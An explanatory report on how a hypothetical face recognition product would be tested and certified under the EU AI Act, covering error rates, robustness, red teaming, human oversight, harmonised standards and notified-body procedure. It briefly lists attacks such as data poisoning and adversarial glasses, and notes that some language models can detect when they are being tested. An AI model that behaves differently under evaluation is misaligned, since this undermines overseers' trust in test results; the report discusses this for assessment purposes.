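Error rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the software that British police use to compare still images with the Police National Database. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, in a limited set of circumstances, the software's false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. In its test of Corsight's live system, the laboratory found no statistically significant demographic differences at two of the match thresholds it examined. This does not show that the groups have equal rates, because a small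 test can miss a real difference.

Small samples can be informative. Eight of ten false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant. But the 95% Wilson interval for eight of ten runs from 49% to 94%. Assuming the alerts were independent, such a result would be unlikely to arise by chance unless about half of the people scanned were Black, though ten alerts are far too few to measure the size of the imbalance.

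### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

A robustness test repeats the measurement under different conditions. Tarnwick might dim the lights, tilt the camera, give the volunteers hats or drop part of the video signal. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system and in its surroundings.

Replaying the same recordings in altered form makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose Tarnwick darkens 500 clips, and the software then fails on 20 it had got right and succeeds on 5 it had got wrong. McNemar's test, one of several in AESIA's guide, uses only the clips whose result changed. It gives (20 − 5)² ÷ (20 + 5) = 9, well above 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Darkness does lower the score, here by three percentage points. Tarnwick should have decided before the test how large a drop it would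 accept.

The weakness of these tests is that they can't cover every combination of conditions. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations, and testing each combination with 2,000 walks would take 486,000 walks. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they can't include conditions they haven't thought of.

Cybersecurity tests look for weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Article 15 names several kinds of attack:

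- *Data poisoning and model poisoning.* Someone tampers with the training data, or with a ready-made component that the developer builds on.
- *Adversarial examples.* Someone designs an input to cause a mistake, such as a pair of patterned glasses that stops the software from matching the wearer's face.
- *Confidentiality attacks.* Someone extracts private information, which for Tarnwick might include photographs from the watch list.

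The usual method is red teaming, in which skilled people try to break the system. The rule of three does not apply to their results because it assumes that future trials resemble past ones, whereas an attacker looks for the one method that works and then reuses it. Three hundred failed attacks therefore show only that this team, with its time and tools, did not find a way in, not that the next attack has less than a 1% chance of success.

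### Testing the guards

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, a deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and immigration authorities. The concert hall planned to have one guard check the alerts, so it will need a second.

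*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. The first is a checklist, which might cover whether the guards have been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a hall could pass even if its guards approve everything on the screen. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period and researchers count how many of its errors the overseers catch. This gives direct evidence, but it is expensive and the results may not apply to another workplace.

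Current practice tends to rely on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks and labels each as a "control", which checks processes and safeguards, or a "test", which checks behaviour. Five of the seven checks for robustness are tests, while all seven for human oversight are controls.

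An experiment seems worth the money for Tarnwick, because so much depends on the guards. The experiment could mix known false matches into an ordinary evening's alerts. If each guard wrongly confirms 20% of them and the two decide independently, both will be wrong about 4% of the time. If the second guard just copies the first, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and the two-person rule won't reduce errors. Guards who know about the experiment will probably be more careful than usual, so it may underestimate their usual error rate.

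The failures can be obvious in hindsight. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was held for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

### Logs and the test report

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened. For remote biometric identification, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An assessor can test this fairly simply by staging a known sequence of events, comparing it with the log, and then trying to alter an entry.

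Under these minimum requirements, the system only has to keep input that led to a match, so the log may contain no trace of a banned visitor whom the software misses. The hall could use such a log to count false alarms after installation, but not misses.

The results then go into the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and an explanation of why those metrics suit the system. Article 15 also requires the provider to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which the hall will receive. A useful entry would state that version 4.2 correctly identified volunteers in 1,920 of 2,000 walks, rather than only that it was "96% accurate". It would also give the match threshold, the length of the watch list, the lighting, the number of volunteers and the results for each group.

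### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Tarnwick may have tested the wrong thing even if all its arithmetic is correct. Its volunteers knew they were being filmed and walked towards the camera. The 96% is then a sound measure of how well the software recognises cooperative people, but the hall is buying it to recognise banned visitors, who may look at the floor.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is meant to. It is a particular problem for language models, because testers want to measure broad qualities such as reasoning or safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model tests at leading conferences. It warns that weak links between test tasks and the quality being tested can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy. It also offers a checklist for designing better tests. The Center for Democracy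 and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Researchers and regulators need different things from a test, which is part of the difficulty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly run tests to compare models with one another. A somewhat artificial test may be adequate for that purpose, as long as every model takes the same one. A regulator needs to know how one system will perform in a particular setting, which even a top ranking does not show.

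Leaked test data is another threat to validity. Many tests for language models are public, and developers train the models on internet text that may include the questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memorised answers instead of ability. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the developer has seen enough results to adjust the model to the test. A separate problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested.

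Scores also depend on how the test is run. If a language model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will report 50%, while a tester who allows five and counts any success will report 97%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentages would think the testers had tested different models.

The length of the watch list has a similar effect for Tarnwick. The software compares each visitor's face with every photograph on the list, so doubling the list roughly doubles the chance of a false match. If Tarnwick measured its 0.1% false match rate with 500 photographs and the hall loads 1,000, the guards can expect the same software to produce about 40 false alarms a day instead of 20.

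## Who may certify, and against which standards

From December 2027, a notified body must assess Tarnwick's face recognition software before sale, unless Tarnwick can fully apply standards that let it assess the software itself. The notified body must be designated under the AI Act, and it needs standards to judge the software against. In late 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the Act and probably no designated notified bodies, so Tarnwick could write a flawless test report and have nobody to submit it to.

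### How a certification body gets its licence

A firm that has certified burglar alarms for years and wants to assess face recognition software under the AI Act would usually follow a four-step route.

1. The firm applies to its country's accreditation body for accreditation to a particular standard and for a particular kind of work. The accreditation body examines the firm's procedures and staff, and usually watches its assessors on the job.
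2. The firm applies to a notifying authority, the public body responsible for designation. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it can judge, and attaches its accreditation certificate. A firm without accreditation can apply too, but has to prove its competence with other documents.
3. The authority checks the firm against the Act's requirements for notified bodies and decides whether to designate it.
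4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited, and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the firm can start work.

The authority then monitors the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

The European Commission's *Article 28* sets rules for the notifying authorities themselves. The officials who decide on a designation must not be the ones who assessed the applicant, and the authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it supervises. Its staff need expertise in fields such as AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights where relevant. A member state may have its accreditation body assess and monitor applicants.

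Countries can divide the work of designating notified bodies among several authorities. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur already designates them for radio equipment, so it expects to do the same for AI in radio equipment while other authorities cover their own sectors, unless the government or legislators decide otherwise.

### Independence, impartiality and competence

Article 31 of the Act sets out the main requirements for notified bodies. The alarm firm must be independent of Tarnwick, its competitors and any other business with an economic interest in the software. It may not advise Tarnwick on how to pass, and its managers and assessors may not take part in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems. If one of its engineers helped Tarnwick choose a match threshold, the firm could not later assess the result.

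A certifier with no ties to Tarnwick can still want to keep it happy as a customer. Impartiality rules are meant to stop this from affecting the certifier's decisions. For example, the standard for product certifiers requires the decision on the certificate to be made by at least one person who took no part in the evaluation. That helps when an assessor has grown friendly with the client, but it does less to counter the whole firm's need for income.

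The alarm firm may find competence the hardest requirement to meet. It needs permanent access to people who understand the relevant types of AI system, the data and the Act's requirements. It may pay a laboratory to run tests, but it must know enough to judge the laboratory's work. For example, an assessor who treated Tarnwick's 100 repeat volunteers as 2,000 separate people would pass software that should fail.

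### Four standards for assessors

Four of the ISO/IEC 17000 standards for assessors matter most for the AI Act.

| Standard | Who it is for | What such a body might determine about Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | How often version 4.2 misses people on the watch list |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether the cameras at a particular venue are suitably installed |
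| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Whether Tarnwick has and follows proper procedures for releasing new versions |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Whether version 4.2 meets the requirements for its intended purpose |

Under the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body both audits the provider's quality management system (QMS) and examines the AI system's technical documentation. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any member state had decided which standard the body must meet. The association of European accreditation bodies had recommended ISO/IEC 17065, reasoning that the procedure involves "more than just a QMS audit" because examining technical documentation is a form of product certification.

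The recommendation is sensible, though not binding. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone would show that the alarm firm can audit Tarnwick's procedures, not that it can judge the software. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 can measure the misses but may not be competent to judge the company.

Makers of certain boats and radio equipment can choose to have their quality system approved under module H. Jacobs and colleagues found that the accreditors often recommend a different standard for this work, ISO/IEC 17021-1, with an added requirement that auditors know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. That recommendation predates the Digital Omnibus, which now guarantees an examination of the AI's documentation as well. By the accreditors' own reasoning about Annex VII, this examination is product certification, so they may need to reconsider their recommendation.

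### The shortage of notified bodies

Probably no bodies had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. The main evidence comes from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. After legislators had agreed on the Omnibus, it warned that designation procedures could begin only once the EU and national governments had adopted implementing rules. It thought this might happen in early 2027 if they acted swiftly.

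National governments are responsible for part of the delay. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that will designate notified bodies. Early in 2026, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several states had not yet designated the national bodies that will enforce the Act. The Commission acknowledged the problem in its 2025 Omnibus proposal and promised guidelines on designation.

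Team-NB was worried about medical devices, whose makers have until August 2028. It calculated that less than two years remained for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies then to assess the devices, and it predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation". Some of this is lobbying, since its members have an interest in easier designation. But they have also been through designation under medical device law, and their calculation is easy to check.

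The timing is worse for Tarnwick. Its deadline is 2 December 2027, so if designation procedures start in February, a notified body would have about ten months to complete them and assess the software. Notified bodies for regulated products can start before their AI Act designation, but no older product law covers face recognition for concert halls, so it has no existing notified bodies. Tarnwick's best chance of avoiding the wait for one is a full set of harmonised standards.

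### How a standard gets legal force

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act's method to European product safety rules rather than to earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. EU product laws have generally left technical details to standards since 1985. Companies may ignore the standards, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the law.

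The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for AI Act standards in May 2023. According to The European Files, a policy magazine, the request covers ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations set up in 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a "public enquiry", and normally vote again on the final text.

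The Commission then checks whether the finished standard fulfils the request and provides the protection the law requires. If so, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which gives systems that meet the standard a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

In its request to the standards organisations, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and only so far as the cited standard covers them. Each candidate standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. If the annex to a cybersecurity standard lists only the cybersecurity requirement, Tarnwick cannot rely on that standard to show that its software is accurate. Even where the presumption applies,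 an authority can try to show that the software breaks the law.

### One finished standard

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They have since finished one of the requested standards, EN 18286, on quality management systems. JTC 21's working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

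The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Two earlier documents give more detail on the individual drafts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is a European Trade Union Confederation publication from November 2025, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) is a Luxembourg data sheet dated July 2026. Drafts on logging and cybersecurity had also appeared in Slovenian editions dated 1 July 2026, which a retailer lists as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

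| Subject | Standard | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; in November 2025 experts were still settling comments on the core process |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development; first working draft was due around December 2025 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development; first working draft was due around December 2025 |
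| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft available in July 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Planned as prEN 18229-2 in 2025; that number now belongs to transparency | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft available in July 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, is of limited use to Tarnwick. JTC 21 wrote it to support Article 17, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a broader suite, most of which doesn't exist yet. Tarnwick can use the standard to organise how it tests and releases software, but to avoid a notified body it also needs standards for the system itself, on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary international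 standard for AI management systems, cannot take the place of those standards because the Commission has not cited it.

The draft standards most relevant to Tarnwick's tests, on bias and on accuracy, were among those furthest from publication. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for developers of general-purpose models. It pointed them instead to a code of practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

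To speed up the work, the board overseeing both standards organisations took exceptional measures in October 2025. If a draft passes the public enquiry vote, the organisations may now publish it without a second vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of experts finish the six most delayed drafts before showing them to the full working groups. ETUC reported that some of the experts objected. The committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to address their concerns. A shorter process helps companies that are waiting for standards, but it gives people outside the drafting groups less opportunity to change the text.

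### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications if the standards organisations refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't match the request. It may also do so if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In each case, there must be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time.

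A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. A provider that departs from the specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so common specifications are somewhat harder to ignore than a standard.

The missed deadlines seem to meet the first of these conditions for most of the requested standards. Legislators instead postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which gave JTC 21 more time. This was probably easier than asking the Commission to write detailed specifications for accuracy, bias and cybersecurity itself, but that fallback has therefore not been tried.

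### Whether standards bodies should settle questions of rights

Standards bodies are used to questions such as how much weight a lift cable must hold, but JTC 21 also has to deal with discrimination. Suppose Tarnwick's software wrongly flags 0.05% of white visitors and 0.15% of Black visitors. Engineers can specify how to measure that gap and how many volunteers the test needs, but they are not specially qualified to decide how large a gap the public should tolerate.

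Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies appear to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the standards committee JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Civil society accounted for 9%. These figures make it hard to present the committee as a cross-section of the people the standards will affect, though they are not evidence that companies weakened any particular clause.

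The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. The group had asked for the affiliations in 2025, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

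In written answers to the group, the European Commission (2025) had already accepted that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It said it had asked CEN and CENELEC to make the process inclusive and gather expertise in rights.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described closer supervision. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it said it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. That division of labour would be a problem for the limit on Tarnwick's error gap, which would look like technical content in a standard but would also set how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

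In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not yet satisfied and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). Her office later found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but it still called for greater openness. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, also addresses this openness. By then the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard, which is about company procedures, and had not yet had to approve a final standard on bias.

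Defenders of standards reply that nobody can assess a system against a duty as vague as "an appropriate level of accuracy". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says EN 18286 turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", and notes that ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed from the beginning. Without an agreed standard, the alarm firm would have to work out for itself what the law requires of Tarnwick. Another notified body might reach a different conclusion, and neither would have to hold a public enquiry first. Private bodies would still make the decision about rights, with less public scrutiny.

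This is a good argument for having standards, but not for having JTC 21 write the parts that involve rights. Corporate Europe Observatory complained mostly about who writes standards and how openly, not about whether they should exist. As a compromise, JTC 21 could specify how to measure a gap in error rates, and the Commission could set the limit on that gap through common specifications. The Commission would then have to defend the limit in public. It would also need evidence for different limits in different uses, since a false match at a concert hall and one in a police investigation do different amounts of harm.

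JTC 21 may avoid the question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect its standard on accuracy to let providers set their own pass marks. If the standard on bias does the same, Tarnwick will choose its own limit for the gap between Black and white visitors, and any notified body that assesses the software will have to decide whether to accept that limit.

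## How a certification body assesses an application, step by step

Suppose a notifying authority designates the alarm firm in 2027, and Tarnwick asks the firm to assess version 4.2 of its software. The firm and Tarnwick must follow the procedure in *Annex VII* of the AI Act. The firm audits Tarnwick's quality management system and examines the software's technical documentation, and Tarnwick needs a favourable decision on each.

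Annex VII specifies what the firm must decide and what it may demand, but not how many records it should sample or how it should grade the faults it finds. For now, those details have to come from the ISO/IEC standards for certification bodies. prEN 18285, a European standard in preparation, should add AI-specific details. According to VDE, a German engineering association that also tests and certifies products, the standard will include assessment phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

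| Step | What Tarnwick supplies | What the firm does | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Two applications with supporting files | Checks that it is competent to do the work and that the files are complete | A contract | The firm turns the application down |
| Audit of the company | Procedures, records and staff to interview | Compares the procedures with the Act and with what staff actually do | A reasoned decision on the quality management system | Tarnwick leaves a serious fault uncorrected |
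| Examination of the software | Technical documentation, access to data, extra tests | Checks the evidence and runs its own tests if necessary | An evaluation file | The evidence is missing or shows that the software falls short |
| Decision | Answers to any remaining questions | Has someone new review the file | A certificate or a reasoned refusal | The reviewer finds the file unconvincing |
| Surveillance | Access to premises and notice of changes | Audits the company periodically and may test the software again | Audit reports | The firm suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate |

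### The application and the contract

Tarnwick first has to check that the alarm firm is designated to assess its product. The European Union's Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The alarm firm needs code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and presumably also AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. A body designated only for emotion recognition could not assess the product.

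Tarnwick then submits two applications. The company application describes the quality management system, explains how Tarnwick keeps it effective and lists every AI system it covers. The other application contains the technical documentation for version 4.2. Read literally, Annex VII also requires the company application to include the technical documentation for every system on the list, so a provider with six products would need six complete files even if it wanted a certificate for only one.

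With each application, Tarnwick must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Otherwise it could apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* explains that each notified body designs its own application form. Spain's notified body for medical devices, for example, wants the documentation sorted into folders that follow the sections of the medical device regulation. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission has to produce and notified bodies must accept.

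Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, the firm must review the application before it starts work. It must confirm that it has the necessary skills and that both sides agree on what it will certify. The two then sign a contract that cannot guarantee certification but obliges Tarnwick to give access, report changes and avoid misleading claims about the certificate.

AESIA says that notified bodies often reject an initial request because they can see the product would fail, and the manufacturer has to fix the faults before trying again. Counting only formal refusals would therefore underestimate how many products fall short.

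Annex VII assessments have no track record yet on cost or duration, because probably no notified body has been designated. The Act sets no prices but requires lower fees for small companies, in proportion to their size. The best available guide to timing is medical devices in Spain, where AESIA puts the average at roughly 6 to 12 months from application to approval and says it has been approaching 18. If designation procedures start in February 2027, even a six-month assessment would leave authorities only about four months to designate the alarm firm before Tarnwick's December deadline.

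### The audit of the company

Article 17 of the Act lists 13 aspects that a quality management system must cover, such as testing, data management and the monitoring of products after sale. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft of the European standard on these systems, equates "quality" with compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so the term has little to do with how good a product is.

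Auditors of management systems usually work in two stages. They first read the company's procedures to decide whether it is ready for a visit, and then visit to check whether staff follow the procedures. The auditor of Tarnwick, the alarm firm, might pick the release of version 4.1 and ask for its risk analysis, its test plan and the two approvals that Tarnwick's rules require. The auditor would also check the dates on these documents. If Tarnwick added the pass mark to the plan two days after the test, it did not set the pass mark in advance, even if its procedures require this.

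The auditor would also look at what happened after the release. If a venue had complained that the software kept flagging the same innocent season-ticket holder, the auditor would ask who received the complaint, whether anyone investigated it and whether the next version was any better.

The firm then sends Tarnwick its conclusions and a reasoned decision. If it rejects the quality management system, the software cannot get a certificate either, because Annex VII provides only for assessing systems covered by an approved quality management system.

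### How nonconformities are graded and closed

The grades come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit management systems. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. If one of ten releases lacks a second approval because a manager was on holiday, the nonconformity is probably minor. It would be major if six lacked one, or if Tarnwick had released a version without testing it. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also amount to a major one, since they suggest that the procedure itself isn't working.

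To close a nonconformity, Tarnwick has to correct the fault, find its cause and prevent the fault from happening again. It could correct the fault by having the manager review the release after all, and deal with the cause by changing the release tool so that nobody can publish a version without two approvals.

For a major nonconformity, the firm must verify these measures before it can certify the management system. If it can't do so within six months of the end of the audit, it has to repeat the main stage. For a minor nonconformity, the firm only has to accept Tarnwick's plan and can check the results at the next audit.

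The AI Act itself has no such grades. A quality management system can be sound despite a missing signature in its files, so a plan to fix a minor fault there may be enough. A plan is less likely to be enough for a fault in the software, because Annex VII allows a certificate only if the system "is in conformity" with the requirements. If version 4.2 misses too many people on the watch list, the firm can't certify it based on Tarnwick's promise that version 4.3 will do better. But it can attach conditions to a certificate, such as limiting use to well-lit indoor entrances if the evidence covers nothing else.

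### From the documents to the data

The assessor first reviews the software's technical documentation. For each requirement, from risk management to cybersecurity, the assessor looks for evidence that version 4.2 meets it.

Tarnwick can shorten this work in several ways. If the company trained and tested its software on data that reflect the places and people the software is meant for, the Act presumes that it meets the requirement for data to suit their setting. A certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme creates a similar presumption for the matters it covers. The Omnibus added that systems meeting certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Notified bodies must also take account of reports from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under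 an authority's supervision.

The assessor will often need more than the documentation. Tarnwick may state in its file that nobody in the test set also appeared in the training data, but the assessor can verify this only by checking the data. Annex VII gives the assessor "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, though only where relevant and as far as its task requires. This access may be remote, with security safeguards. That is useful for Tarnwick, whose data consist of thousands of people's faces, because the assessor could search for duplicates on Tarnwick's own servers without taking a copy away.

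### Further tests

The firm may ask for more evidence or tell Tarnwick to run more tests. Tarnwick's 2,000 walks came from only 100 volunteers, so the assessor might ask it to recruit several hundred more. The assessor could also specify that some of them look at the floor, as a banned visitor might.

If the provider's tests still don't satisfy the firm, it must "itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This wording makes the firm's own testing close to a duty rather than an option. An assessor who doubts the provider's results can't simply record the doubt and approve the system.

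The meaning of "directly" is less clear for a firm without its own laboratory. Article 33 of the Act lets notified bodies subcontract tasks if the provider agrees, but they remain fully responsible for the work. The sensible reading is that the firm may hire a laboratory but may not leave the test to Tarnwick. Because Tarnwick must agree to the subcontracting, it has some influence over who tests its software, although refusing every laboratory the firm suggests is unlikely to help its application.

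### Access to the trained model

Everything so far treats the software as a box that takes in pictures and produces alerts. Looking inside requires access to the model and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. The firm gets this access only if all of these conditions hold:

- The access is necessary to assess whether the software meets the requirements.
- The firm has tried every other reasonable means of checking this, and they have proved insufficient.
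- The firm gives reasons for its request.

Even then, laws on intellectual property and trade secrets apply. Providers have good reason to want strict conditions, since anyone who copied the parameters could run Tarnwick's main product without paying for it.

However, the conditions can leave weaknesses undetected. For example, an assessor may want to know whether patterned glasses can hide a banned visitor from the system. With the parameters, the assessor can calculate which changes to a picture would reduce the match score most, but without them has to try one pattern after another and may give up before finding one that works. The assessor may then mistake the failed search for evidence that the system is secure, and not realise that the other means were insufficient.

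Annex VII does not specify who settles a disagreement about whether the firm has exhausted the alternatives. The firm has some leverage because it can refuse a certificate if Tarnwick has not shown that the software meets the requirements. But a firm that wants to keep its customer may prefer not to ask. Notified bodies that assess AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices have the same powers over data, tests and models, and face the same limits.

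### Who decides, and what they can decide

Someone other than the evaluator decides whether to grant the certificate, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires. An evaluator who made this decision would be reviewing their own judgments, because by then they have chosen which tests to demand and accepted some of the engineers' explanations.

A decision-maker who took no part in the evaluation can rely only on what is in the file. If the evaluator accepted the low-light results because an engineer explained them convincingly in conversation, the file will have a gap, and the decision-maker can send it back. Separating the two roles works less well when the evaluator never looked for some of the evidence, because the file may seem complete without it. It also requires at least two people who understand face recognition, which a small certification body may find difficult to provide.

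The AI Act doesn't contain this rule in so many words. It would apply to the alarm firm through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065.

If the software meets the requirements, the firm issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate lists the provider, the system, the conclusions and any conditions. It must also contain the information needed to evaluate whether the software conforms and, where applicable, to check it while in use.

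If the software does not meet the requirements, the firm must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. AESIA says that the provider cannot apply again until it has changed the system or the documentation meant to show that the system conforms. Better documentation is sometimes enough, for example if Tarnwick did the right tests but reported them badly. If the firm refused the certificate because of the training data, such as when almost all the faces were of people under 50, Tarnwick must retrain the software before it can apply again.

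Tarnwick can't secretly take the same application to a more lenient firm, because it would have to declare that it had not submitted the application elsewhere, and Article 45 of the Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

An applicant can appeal the certification body's decision. Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not specify who should hear the appeal. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certification bodies to have their own appeal process, decided by people who had no part in the original work. An appeal may help if the assessor misread a requirement or overlooked a test report, but not if the software's error rate is too high.

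### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

Tarnwick's certificate can last up to four years, the maximum for systems on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the maximum is five. The firm can renew the certificate for further periods of the same length, but must reassess the software each time.

In the meantime, the firm must carry out "periodic audits" of the quality management system and send Tarnwick a report on each one. It may visit the places where Tarnwick designs, develops and tests its software, and it may test version 4.2 again. Annex VII sets no frequency for the audits, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires at least one each calendar year. AESIA offers medical devices as a model, with annual audits, unannounced visits and recertification every five years.

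Jacobs and colleagues give two reasons why these surveillance visits matter. Whether a company follows its own procedures only becomes clear over time, and an AI system can get worse or more biased in use, for instance when its outputs influence the data it later learns from. The visits let the firm check whether Tarnwick's own monitoring would detect such changes.

If the firm finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. Suppose a new test shows that the software misses far more people when they wear medical masks. The firm could set Tarnwick a deadline to fix this and leave the certificate unchanged if Tarnwick meets it. If Tarnwick doesn't, the firm might restrict the certificate to venues where visitors show their faces. The firm has to give reasons, and Tarnwick can appeal.

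A certifier's conduct can also put a certificate at risk. If a notifying authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the alarm firm's designation, it must assess the effect on the firm's certificates and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The authority must also make the firm suspend or withdraw any certificates the firm should not have issued. If the firm loses its designation completely, Tarnwick's certificate can remain valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirms that the software poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

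### Changes after certification

Tarnwick must tell the firm before changing its approved quality management system or adding a product to the list of covered systems. The firm then decides whether its approval still stands or it needs to reassess Tarnwick.

The rules for the software itself are stricter. Tarnwick must report any planned change that "could affect" version 4.2's intended purpose or whether it meets the requirements. It must also report any such change it discovers has already happened. The certification body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate can cover the change or the software needs a new assessment. A supplement expires when the certificate does.

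A new assessment is necessary when the change is a substantial modification, but it is hard to tell which changes qualify. The Act's definition allows some changes to be handled with a supplement, since a change that could have affected compliance may turn out not to. But Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Under that wording, nearly every unplanned change that Tarnwick has to report would need a new assessment.

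| Change to version 4.2 | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A new colour scheme for the settings menu | No report needed |
| A new camera driver that might alter image quality | Report; a supplement if tests show no effect |
| A new face-matching model | Probably a new assessment |
| Use by shops to recognise customers' emotions | A new assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |

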